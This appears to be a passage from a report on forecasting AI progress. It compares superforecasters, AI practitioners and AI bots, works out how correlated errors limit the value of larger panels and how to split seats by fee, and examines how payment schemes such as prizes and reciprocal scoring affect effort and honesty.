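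LEAP's question has a different problem because its long deadline hides errors about timing. A forecaster who said 60% by 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, but could have expected the breakthrough in either 2027 or 2038. Forecasts for the nearest dates therefore deserve most of the weight when organisers compare groups.

### One surprise or many

So far, superforecasters seem to have made more wrong predictions about AI progress than practitioners have. That difference is weaker evidence about their skill if the same event caused most of the errors. For example, a better training method raises scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, so forecasters who didn't foresee it will be wrong about all three. Epoch AI noticed that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all depend on one general ability.

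The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that when practitioners beat superforecasters on one AI question, they tend to beat them on others too, and that *r* is the correlation between their leads on any two questions. Then *n* questions carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The table shows what this does to a test with 10 questions and one with 100 (author's calculations).

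| Correlation between questions | 10 questions are worth | 100 questions are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI questions. If it is near 0.5, a funder would learn almost nothing about who forecasts best by adding ninety more benchmark questions to a survey.

How much better the specialists look on the four AI results from 2022 depends on whether those results were independent. If they were, the specialists' forecasts implied about a 1 in 500 chance that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, so the specialists look about 65 times better. If one underlying surprise produced all four, the chance of the whole set is just the chance of the least likely result, the olympiad gold, which specialists put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. The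 specialists then look less than four times better, and something with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve (author's calculations). Few people would reorganise a budget because of one such event.

Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasting researchers disagree about whether their usual methods work for AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, and adjust it slightly for the case at hand. People who reason from a big idea normally do worse. Some researchers think these methods are still sound. They see the underestimates of AI between 2022 and 2026 as one big correlated failure, and think forecasters should expect progress to fall back towards the historical average. Others think the methods fail for AI. The big idea that more computing power and data reliably produce better models may have done better than the base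 rate.

One way to choose between these explanations is to count separate forecasting occasions, since forecasters can adjust after a surprise. The forecasts were too low in 2021, in 2022, for most of LEAP's members in 2025, and again in the summer of 2026, when the leading forecasters gave 5%. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low each time, the chance of all four missing on the same side would be 1 in 8 (author's calculation), so the count is only weak evidence against the single-surprise explanation. It also leaves out the AI Digest survey, which was about right on benchmarks, and the economic and computing forecasts that were too high.

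Base rates may not be the real problem either, because a forecaster has to choose which base rate to use. The past growth rate of AI ability is a much better guide than its level in a typical past year. Todd admits to two mistakes here. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a benchmark score can double repeatedly at a steady pace, so that moving from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as moving from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects equal gains in percentage points will be surprised by each jump.

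People who know AI well could also make either mistake, and a superforecaster could learn to avoid both in an afternoon. If these mistakes were the main causes of the practitioners' advantage, a short briefing on how benchmark scores grow would remove much of it. No one has tested this, although a test would cost very little.

There is a good case that forecasts of fast AI progress are wrong about real work, which matters more than benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that new data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. Naam adds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than those trends predicted. If that is right, the people who best predicted benchmark scores could be poor guides to AI's economic effects. Todd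 agrees that there have been no large effects on employment or GDP, and most forecasters expected none by now. A funder who cares about jobs should therefore not choose a panel by its record on FrontierMath.

### Whether company leaders knew more

Todd's most surprising claim is that the heads of AI companies predicted progress best. Todd says they were a little too optimistic, but that assuming anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have worked pretty well. This rule is a useful and free way to interpret press interviews, but Todd worked it out after the fact, and it is hard to prove wrong because it allows up to three times the promised period.

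*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions, and only the olympiad gold had come true. The failures included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest. Its verdicts are also compatible with Todd's, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the site and as a near hit under Todd's rule.

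Leaders of AI companies have better information than outsiders because they see unreleased models and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. But they also need to raise money and hire staff, and both are easier if people believe major advances are coming soon. People who thought AI would go nowhere didn't found AI companies, so the leaders would have been optimistic whatever they knew. Optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate over the past few years.

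The evidence suggests that optimism explains more of the accuracy than being well informed does. The AI Digest respondents and the staff of the AI Futures Project were close on the 2025 benchmarks, and few of them can have had access to unreleased models. AI 2027, the project's scenario of an especially rapid takeoff, was too slow in places, even though its critics considered it wild. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and Naam counts it among the forecasts that greatly exaggerated the length of real work tasks AI can do. A group that was right because it was well informed should have predicted where progress would be slow as well as where it would be fast. The same test applies to company leaders, but their public statements rarely include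 the probabilities and dates it requires.

### AI forecasters on AI questions

AI forecasters have the same problem. They gave the same 5% as people on the Millennium question, and according to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. General forecasting contests provide little evidence of how well bots predict AI progress. In spring 2026, Metaculus drew its questions from 17 categories, of which AI was one. The professionals answered 99 of them, so an average category had about six (author's calculation). Some of the AI questions are about companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March, and a bot can answer these well but still be very bad at predicting what the next model will do.

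One cause is the short prompt that Metaculus gives to all its own bots, which includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for most subjects, and two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in that contest resolved "No", but it is very bad advice for AI benchmarks. The prompt doesn't explain the errors of the leading commercial systems, which have their own instructions, but they were presumably trained on the same writing about how good forecasters think.

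Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI to assume fast progress doesn't work, because it just raises its estimate on every AI question without working out what would follow. A user could instead ask a conditional question, such as which policy would be best if superintelligence arrived by 2030, but AI is still weak at that kind of forecasting.

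Market prices are no more accurate. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* lists trades in May 2026 at 20 to 23 cents on the dollar, which implies about a one in five chance. Four months later the best score was 94%. The listed trades were worth $10 or less, so the price may have reflected the opinions of very few people.

### Data that would settle it

LEAP already has most of what is needed for a fair test. The institute could add ten AI forecasters for about $400 a round, and a trend rule for free. It would then have to publish scores by group and by question, which would be more useful than another set of medians.

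The questions should resolve soon enough for organisers to learn from the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with organisers tracking each forecaster's accuracy and giving more weight to the accurate ones. The same questions also need to be repeated at regular intervals, because the calculation above shows that adding a new date is more useful than adding a new benchmark. If two groups were equally good, the chance of one of them leading in six consecutive half-year periods would be 1 in 32 (author's calculation), so luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a streak. Six periods would take three years, about as long as LEAP has promised to run.

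Some of the questions should also be ones that an optimist could get wrong. Forecasts of faster progress have done well on benchmark questions, so a test made only of those can't separate knowledge from enthusiasm. Questions about adoption by firms, employment, regulation, public concern and reliability on real work would help. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers a good small-scale design. It covers five areas, from video games to mathematics. For each, it names one task that it gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster should see AI manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, while someone who is merely enthusiastic will see it manage too few of both. AI models did much of the scoring, which makes the exercise cheap enough to repeat with every member of a panel.

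## How many people to pay, and from which groups

Nobody has shown that one group forecasts AI progress much better than the others, so a careful funder will probably want some forecasters from each. LEAP's second round collected answers from 277 practitioners and 58 superforecasters, but a panel of that size is usually only slightly more accurate than one of 30, because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes.

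### The error of an average

Suppose *n* people forecast the same quantity, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use AI in 2030. Part of each person's error is a shared bias, *b*, which has the same direction on every question of that kind. Always underestimating benchmark scores is an example. The rest of the error varies from question to question and averages zero in the long run. Its variance, σ², is the average of its square. The error correlation, ρ, measures how similar two people's varying errors are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same.

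Averaging the forecasts leaves the bias as it was, so the bias adds *b*² to the expected squared error. The varying errors partly cancel. Squaring their sum gives *n* terms in which one person's error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which two people's errors multiply each other, each worth ρσ². The average divides the sum by *n*, so its square divides these terms by *n*². The whole expected squared error is therefore

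*b*² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

The term σ²ρ is the variance from errors that forecasters share on a particular question. These errors may go in the opposite direction on the next question, so they aren't a bias. Hiring more people from the same group shrinks only the other term, σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*.

Suppose there is no bias, a typical person misses by about 20 percentage points (so σ² is 0.04), and ρ is 0.5. The expected squared error is then 0.0400 for one person, 0.0220 for ten and 0.0202 for a hundred, and it can't fall below 0.0200 with any number of people. The typical miss falls from 20 points with one person to 14.8 with ten and 14.2 with a hundred. Going from ten people to a hundred would cost an extra $15,000 a round at LEAP's fee for practitioners. The table shows results for other correlations (author's calculations).

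| People | Practitioners' fees per round | Error if ρ = 0.2 | Error if ρ = 0.5 | Error if ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $167 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | $833 | 0.0144 | 0.0240 | 0.0336 |
| 10 | $1,667 | 0.0112 | 0.0220 | 0.0328 |
| 30 | $5,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 0.0323 |
| 100 | $16,667 | 0.0083 | 0.0202 | 0.0321 |
| No limit | | 0.0080 | 0.0200 | 0.0320 |

Averaging ten people's forecasts gives 90% of the improvement possible from averaging, and averaging a hundred gives 99%, however correlated their errors are. The more correlated the errors, the smaller the possible improvement.

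In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of sources with related errors provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each added source can fall very quickly. If all forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated, the formula for the value of related questions also applies to people, and a panel is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent forecasters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, even thousands of forecasters provide less information than two independent ones.

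### How alike the errors are

Nobody seems to have published an error correlation for AI practitioners. But before any question resolves, an organiser can use the variance of the answers within a panel to estimate σ²(1 − ρ), the part of the formula that averaging removes. On the work-hours question, Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of LEAP's practitioners forecast 9% or less and a quarter forecast more than 30%. If the answers followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 16 points, close to the 14 in the worked example.

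People disagree much more on other questions. A quarter of the practitioners put the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 38 points. The average of ten people drawn at random from the panel would typically differ from the whole panel's average by 12 points, and the average of forty people by about 6 points (author's calculations). Ten people are therefore too few for a question like this one.

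An organiser learns much less from agreement than from disagreement. Errors that forecasters share stay hidden until the question resolves, so the members of a panel may all say 40% and all be wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three AI models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) as forecasters on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (this report's calculation; Spiro gives 1.3).

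That correlation is probably too high for a funder's purposes, because Spiro measures each error as the gap between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. When an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster misses badly in the same direction, so their errors look alike even if their reasoning was unrelated. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If that much of the models' scores was unavoidable bad luck, the correlation between their avoidable errors was about 0.5 (author's rough calculation). The correlation could be much higher or lower, since the crowd also made avoidable mistakes and may have seen news that the models did not get. The models are also old.

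Choosing the most accurate AI systems may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are individually accurate, and when they share a developer or base architecture. In the spring 2026 Metaculus contest, nine of the ten best bots surveyed used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts, according to their developers.

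*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) gives an example from outside forecasting. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one was right.

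Paying several forecasters who make similar errors can waste a lot of money, as forecasts of COVID-19 show. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from many research teams. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined forecast would have been 97% better than the individual models if their errors had been independent and unbiased, but it was only 34% better. With 28 equally good, unbiased models, a correlation of about 0.65 would produce that gain (author's calculation). The models fell into a few families. Errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95, while errors in different families were much less correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated. Adding a model from a new family would have improved the combined forecast more than adding another from an existing family.

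### Adding a different group

The same arithmetic applies to people. Take two large groups with the same σ² and no bias, in which the error correlation is 0.5 between members of the same group and 0.2 between members of different groups. Each group's average has an error variance of 0.5σ². If the two averages get equal weight, the variance of the combination is

¼(0.5σ²) + ¼(0.5σ²) + ½(0.2σ²) = 0.35σ².

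With σ² at 0.04, combining the two groups lowers the error from 0.020 to 0.014, whereas enlarging either group alone could not take it below 0.020. Small groups benefit too. Five LEAP practitioners and five superforecasters would have an error of 0.016 and cost $1,250 a round, while ten practitioners would have an error of 0.022 and cost $1,667 (author's calculations).

With these correlations and equal weights, adding the second group still helps as long as its members' typical errors are no more than about 38% larger than the first group's (author's calculation).

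The 0.2 is an assumption, and it is probably too low. If it were right, the averages of the two groups would typically differ by slightly more than one standard deviation of the answers inside either group. But Murphy and colleagues describe practitioners and superforecasters as largely aligned, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. Two groups that give nearly the same answers must make nearly the same mistakes, so the correlation between LEAP's two groups is probably not far below the correlation inside each. If it is 0.45, mixing the groups would reduce the variance only from 0.5σ² to 0.475σ².

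Dividing practitioners by profession doesn't seem to help either. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. A funder who wants forecasters whose errors differ may have to look for people who work from different evidence, such as managers trying to introduce AI into ordinary firms.

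AI forecasters may share human forecasters' biases, because they learned from what people wrote. Spiro compared how far the three models and the Metaculus crowd leaned towards "yes" in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT came out, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, and both groups leaned towards "yes" by 25 points on technology questions. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, but with only five subjects and a few dozen later questions, the change could easily be due to chance.

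If panel members consult the same AI models, the groups will also become more alike. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched and found no clear sign of it. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its questions were all written before June 2022. An organiser could ask members to record a forecast before and after consulting an AI system.

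### Dividing seats by price

Seats in different groups cost different amounts, so a funder also has to decide how many to buy from each. The simplest case has two groups with independent errors, equal weight and the same individual variance, *v*, inside each. The number of seats then affects the error only through

(*v*/4)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

Adding one person to a group of *n* lowers the error by about *v*/(4*n*²) and costs that group's fee, *c*. The budget lowers the error most when the last dollar spent on each group lowers it by the same amount, which happens when *c*₁*n*₁² equals *c*₂*n*₂². The number of people in each group should therefore be proportional to one over the square root of its fee. LEAP pays a practitioner twice as much as a superforecaster, so the rule gives √2, or about 1.4, superforecasters for each practitioner. Practitioners still get about 59% of the money.

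The rule also works if the groups' errors are correlated, because the shared error doesn't depend on the number of seats. If one group's individual errors are more spread out, its number of seats increases in proportion to the spread, because there is more error to average out. Practitioners and superforecasters would get equal numbers of seats if practitioners' individual errors were about 40% more spread out than superforecasters'.

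With $5,000 a round, a funder could pay 18 practitioners and 24 superforecasters. LEAP's fees for its two groups came to $51,000 in its second round. With the correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 and equal weight for each group, the small panel would have a squared error of 0.0145 and LEAP's panel 0.0141, which correspond to typical misses of 12.0 and 11.9 points (author's calculations).

AI forecasters are cheaper still, at about $40 for a round of five questions. They cost a quarter as much as practitioners, but the rule gives only two of them for each practitioner because extra seats lose value quickly. If their errors are more alike than people's, even two is too many.

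Finding and keeping forecasters also costs money, on top of their fees. About 7% of the practitioners LEAP approached took part, compared with 60 of the 67 superforecasters it invited. If these costs make a practitioner four times as expensive as a superforecaster in total, the ratio rises from 1.4 superforecasters per practitioner to two.

LEAP does the reverse, with almost five practitioners for each superforecaster. This makes sense because LEAP exists mainly to describe what practitioners think. Errors that practitioners share are part of the opinion LEAP measures, so they don't make the survey less accurate. The only error that matters comes from who happened to answer, and it keeps falling as the panel grows.

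LEAP also compares its four communities, which had about 69 members each in the second round. On the Millennium question, with its 38-point spread, the difference between two groups of 69 would have a standard error of about 6 points (author's calculation). LEAP therefore could not reliably detect a gap much smaller than 13 points between, say, economists and industry staff, and is arguably too small for comparing communities. A funder who copies its proportions to get accurate forecasts pays for a comparison it doesn't need.

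### Fewer people with better records

The formula also assumes that all forecasters are equally skilled. When they are not, a small panel of the best forecasters can outperform a larger one. In the ACE tournament, two dozen superforecasters beat several hundred ordinary forecasters.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), a draft of the paper published in 2014 as *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, compared following the economist with the best record, averaging everyone's forecasts, and averaging the forecasts of a few of the best. It used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, which professional economists made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average economist's.

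| Method | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- |
| Follow the economist with the best recent record | 15% |
| Follow the economist with the best long-run record | 10% |
| Average everyone | 21% |
| Average the two to ten with the best recent records | 26% |
| Average the two to ten with the best long-run records | 24% |

Following the single best economist did badly because the most accurate economist in one period rarely stays the most accurate. Sung Won Sohn ranked first among roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* panel for the second half of 2005, but 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year. Averaging the forecasts of a few of the best economists protects against relying on one whose accuracy drops. Averaging the three with the best recent records was enough to beat the full panel, while ranking by long-run record required six.

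In 40 sets of laboratory estimates, such as guesses of distances and prices, groups of people chosen only for the accuracy of their last answer never beat the average of everyone, but groups of seven chosen on their whole record did. The published version of the study covers 90 datasets and recommends about five judges. In Duke Fuqua's article *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, Soll, who teaches at the school, says the method suits cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people to choose from.

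People who use the method tend to choose too few forecasters. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students pick from 11 economists before each of 24 forecasts of an interest rate, and paid the students for accuracy. Only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. When students could pick any number, the most common choice was two. Always averaging the top two would have given an average error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.48 for all 11 and 0.46 for the top six.

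A mediocre forecaster can improve the group's forecast by making mistakes that nobody else makes. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* scores each judge by how much the group's forecast improves or worsens when that judge is included, then drops everyone who makes it worse. This beat an unweighted average in a test with 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes a similar argument about combining AI models, whose errors it treats as partly caused by one hidden factor they all share. One developer in the Metaculus contest added xAI's Grok to a set of models for this reason.

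Still, adding more varied forecasters can make a group worse if they are less skilled. The large teams of bots that did worse than the top ten in the Metaculus contests presumably made more varied errors, but their members were also less accurate.

Forecasters' track records on AI questions take a long time to build up. If one surprise explains most of the early results, a ranking based on them will mainly pick out people whose general optimism about AI progress happened to fit that year, and they will tend to be wrong together when progress slows. A funder could start with about 40 people and cut the panel to ten only after results have arrived from several separate dates.

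### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

The largest flaw in these calculations is that they set bias to zero. Suppose forecasters underestimate benchmark scores by 20 points on average, with the other values as before. This bias adds 0.04 to the error at any panel size, so a panel of ten has an error of 0.062 and a panel of a hundred has an error of 0.0602. Halving the bias would reduce the ten-person panel's error to 0.032 (author's calculations). Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, so how many forecasters to pay may be one of the less important decisions a funder makes.

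Mixing groups can also reduce accuracy if their forecasts are biased. Averaging works best when the groups' forecasts fall on either side of the truth. In LEAP's first round, the median practitioner expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Averaging the two medians would have given 62.5%, which is further from the truth than the practitioners' forecast.

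The same can happen with superforecasters. If practitioners' forecasts are 10 points too low and superforecasters' are 20 points too low, practitioners alone have an error of 0.030 in large groups, while an equal mixture has an error of 0.0365, even with the favourable correlation of 0.2. The best mixture would give practitioners about 94% of the weight (author's calculations). On subjects where neither group is biased, the equal mixture is again more accurate, so a funder may want different weights for forecasts of benchmark scores and of economic effects.

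An organiser can correct for a known bias, but a bias learned from one group at one time may not carry over. If past forecasts were 20 points too low, adding 20 points to the next ones costs nothing and could reduce error more than adding any number of new members. The AI Digest respondents, however, were only about 7 points too low on average across four benchmarks scored in percentages (SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath). Adding 20 points to each of their forecasts would have nearly doubled their average squared error (author's calculation).

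## What payment does to effort, honesty and participation

Choosing good forecasters achieves little if they skip the survey, rush through it or enter a number they don't believe. Pay can influence all three problems, but a payment that fixes one may have no effect on another or make it worse. For example, LEAP's flat fee gives practitioners a financial reason to finish each survey but not to think hard about it.

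### Getting people to take part

Nobody knows whether a higher fee would have brought more laboratory staff into LEAP, but the organisers had enough names to test for a large effect. LEAP's industry lists had 1,640 people, of whom about 3.5% took part. If LEAP had randomly offered some of them a larger fee, about 630 invitations at each fee would have given it an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 7% to 10% among practitioners in general, would take about 1,350 invitations at each fee, or two-thirds of everyone LEAP approached (author's calculations).

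A higher fee can be poor value even if it recruits more people, because the organiser also has to pay it to those who would have joined for less. Suppose that out of 1,000 invited practitioners, 70 would accept $167 a survey and 100 would accept $333. Paying the higher fee raises the cost of a round from $11,700 to $33,300, or about $720 a survey for each of the 30 extra members (author's illustration). Offering more only to the hardest people to recruit avoids most of this cost, as long as the other members don't object.

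How an organiser divides up the fee also matters. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecaster Incentives* describes an early scheme that paid academics $100 for every ten surveys, up to $500 per person, plus $500 to each of the 20 people who completed the most surveys in a year. Neither payment depended on accuracy, and the second rewarded speed. The platform later switched to paying $200 for completing 80% of the surveys in six months. If there are 20 surveys, a member earns the full $200 on completing the sixteenth and nothing more after that, and someone who has missed five has no financial reason to continue. This scheme suits an organiser who needs the same people in every round, while LEAP's payment per survey works better for busy people who sometimes miss a month.

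### What it costs to pay for effort

To reward thinking, an organiser can offer a fixed sum minus *s* dollars times the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster would say *q* without doing any research and believes *p* after doing some. Someone who goes on saying *q* should expect a score (*q* − *p*)² worse than someone who says *p*. On average, the research therefore earns the forecaster

*s*(*p* − *q*)².

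If *s* is $100, moving from 30% to 50% earns the forecaster $4. LEAP's fee comes to $227 an hour for a practitioner who takes the median time. If the research took an hour and the forecaster values their time at that rate, *s* would have to be about $5,700 to repay it. The table shows the *s* that repays an hour of research at different hourly rates (author's calculations).

| How far an hour of research moves the forecast | At $25 an hour (RAND's professionals) | At $56 an hour (LEAP's superforecasters) | At $227 an hour (LEAP's practitioners) |
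| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | $10,000 | $22,400 | $90,800 |
| 10 points | $2,500 | $5,600 | $22,700 |
| 20 points | $625 | $1,400 | $5,675 |
| 40 points | $156 | $350 | $1,419 |

Forecasters also don't know what their research will show when they decide whether to do it. On many questions, they can expect an hour of reading to change their forecast by only a few percentage points.

Few panel members would agree to pay for a bad forecast, so the fixed sum has to be at least *s*. With *s* at $5,675, someone who says 50% collects $4,256 on a single question whatever the outcome. At that rate, asking 277 practitioners five questions would cost about $5.9 million a round (author's calculation). The funder could buy the same hour directly for $227, though with no guarantee that the practitioner would spend it well.

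### What a small prize did

The calculation assumes that forecasters respond only to money, and small prizes seem to have a larger effect than it predicts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, paid 1,284 online survey workers $5 each to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that its five most accurate members would each win $100. They told a control group that nobody would score their forecasts and that five members drawn at random would each win $100. A third group could win the prize by predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters. Seventeen superforecasters also took the survey, for $25 and a chance at a prize.

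The table gives error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. The typical control-group member scores below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised the average.

| Group | People | Error of the typical member | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against what happened | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
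| Scored against the superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters, scored against what happened | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

The prize was worth about $1.20 per person in both of the first two groups, so the improvement came from tying the money to accuracy. Financial gain could still explain the extra effort. These workers earned about $7 an hour, so four extra minutes would have paid off if they raised the chance of winning from 1.2% to 1.7%. Four minutes are worth about $15 to a practitioner who values an hour at $227, and a prize of this size wouldn't cover that (author's calculations). The experiment is therefore good evidence that small prizes work for low-paid workers, but weaker evidence about practitioners.

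Choosing superforecasters helped more than scoring ordinary workers. Superforecasters beat the scored workers by 0.34 standard deviations, while scoring improved ordinary workers by 0.19 (author's calculation). The superforecasters also spent three times as long, for about $11 an hour. They presumably enjoy forecasting or care about being right.

An organiser can appeal to such motives almost for free. Murphy and colleagues plan to show LEAP's members how their forecasts compare with other people's and how accurate they have been as questions resolve. This could matter more than a prize to a well-paid researcher who dislikes losing to colleagues. But some of the other motives can make forecasts less accurate. Murphy and colleagues warn that respondents may use a survey to express what they want instead of what they expect. Someone who hopes that a forecast will frighten politicians into action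 has a reason to give a higher number than they believe, and a prize worth a few dollars is unlikely to outweigh that.

LEAP also dropped people who made almost no effort, meaning those who both averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. This excluded two practitioners and 35 members of the public, or 0.5% and 2.5% of their groups. Karger and colleagues excluded 13% of their online workers, for finishing in under 15 minutes, failing checks of attention or understanding, or giving impossible answers. LEAP's rule catches only the laziest respondents, and people can pass it by having a chatbot write their explanations. Some careless answers can be detected from the forecasts themselves. When members forecast that the best FrontierMath score in a future year would be below the 19% that AI had already reached, LEAP raised their answers to 19%. Such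 corrections affected fewer than 1% of all forecasts.

### Why prizes for the best can reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a financial incentive to be honest only if their payment rises in proportion to their score. Witkowski et al. (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that organisers rarely pay this way outside laboratories. Most contests reward only the top-ranked entrants, so an entrant wants to beat the others, and an accurate forecast that matches everyone else's won't do that.

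Suppose 100 people enter a contest with ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, and all of them believe that each event has a 70% chance of happening. If they all report 70%, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one of them lies and reports 100% on every question, that person's expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. But their chance of winning rises to 15%, because they finish first if at least nine of the ten events happen (author's calculation).

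Asking more questions weakens the temptation to exaggerate. With 30 questions, the same exaggerator wins about 3% of the time. With 50, the chance is 0.7%, which is lower than an honest forecaster's, although exaggerating on only a few questions might still improve the odds. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, and AI questions often aren't. If a single advance in training would make all ten events happen, the exaggerator's chance of winning is close to 70% again. A top prize for AI forecasts would therefore attract entries that bet on a breakthrough in every question or a slowdown in every question, and the winner's luck would look like exceptional skill.

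Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, citing a 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) made the same criticism of Metaculus's tournaments in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, and added that such prizes discourage people from sharing information because it helps their rivals. This is a loss if sharing information helped make superforecaster teams accurate. The title of superforecaster is also a prize for the top 2%, so some people may have won it with bold guesses, though they would usually have done worse the following year.

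A bonus for the more accurate half of a panel, like the $300 that the Social Science Prediction Platform offered, can encourage members to stay close to the forecasts they expect others to make. A member who expects to finish slightly above the middle can protect the bonus this way. If many members do this, the organiser pays several hundred people for nearly the same forecast.

An organiser can encourage honest forecasts with a fixed prize by awarding it through a lottery. With 100 entrants, everyone starts with a 1% chance of winning, which rises if their Brier score is better than the average of the others' scores and falls if it is worse, in proportion to the gap. The chance of winning is then linear in the score, so forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe. But the lottery barely rewards effort. If the prize is $1,000, a forecaster whose score is 0.1 better than the others'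 average has a 1.1% chance instead of 1%, which is worth an extra $1 (author's calculation). An organiser with a fixed prize therefore has to choose between rewarding the best forecasters strongly, which encourages exaggeration, and rewarding honest forecasts so weakly that hardly anyone would work for the prize.

The damage from exaggeration may be smaller in practice. Karger and colleagues paid only the top five of more than 400 workers, which should encourage exaggeration, yet the typical forecast still became more accurate. Most of those workers probably never thought about strategy, but professional forecasters and mathematically trained AI researchers are more likely to do so. LEAP can limit the harm by making its accuracy prizes small and numerous, but the institute has not yet published the full rules for calculating them.

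### Questions that resolve too late to pay on

A funder can't pay for the accuracy of a forecast about 2040 until at least 2041. At 5% interest, a dollar paid then is worth about 50 cents today, so the *s* needed to repay an hour of a practitioner's research roughly doubles, to about $11,000 (author's calculation). Forecasters also have to believe that someone will still be there to pay them, and LEAP has committed to only three years.

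Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for questions to resolve by scoring forecasters against one another's forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' version, the organiser divides people with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other group to try to forecast accurately, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

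Whether a prize for matching answers encourages careful work depends on what people expect of each other. Karger and colleagues give the example of an organiser who asks Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and awards a prize only if their answers match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and any of these answers wins if all three give it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works carefully, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they can expect to win only by answering 500 million. So the method needs at least a few people whose diligence the others trust.

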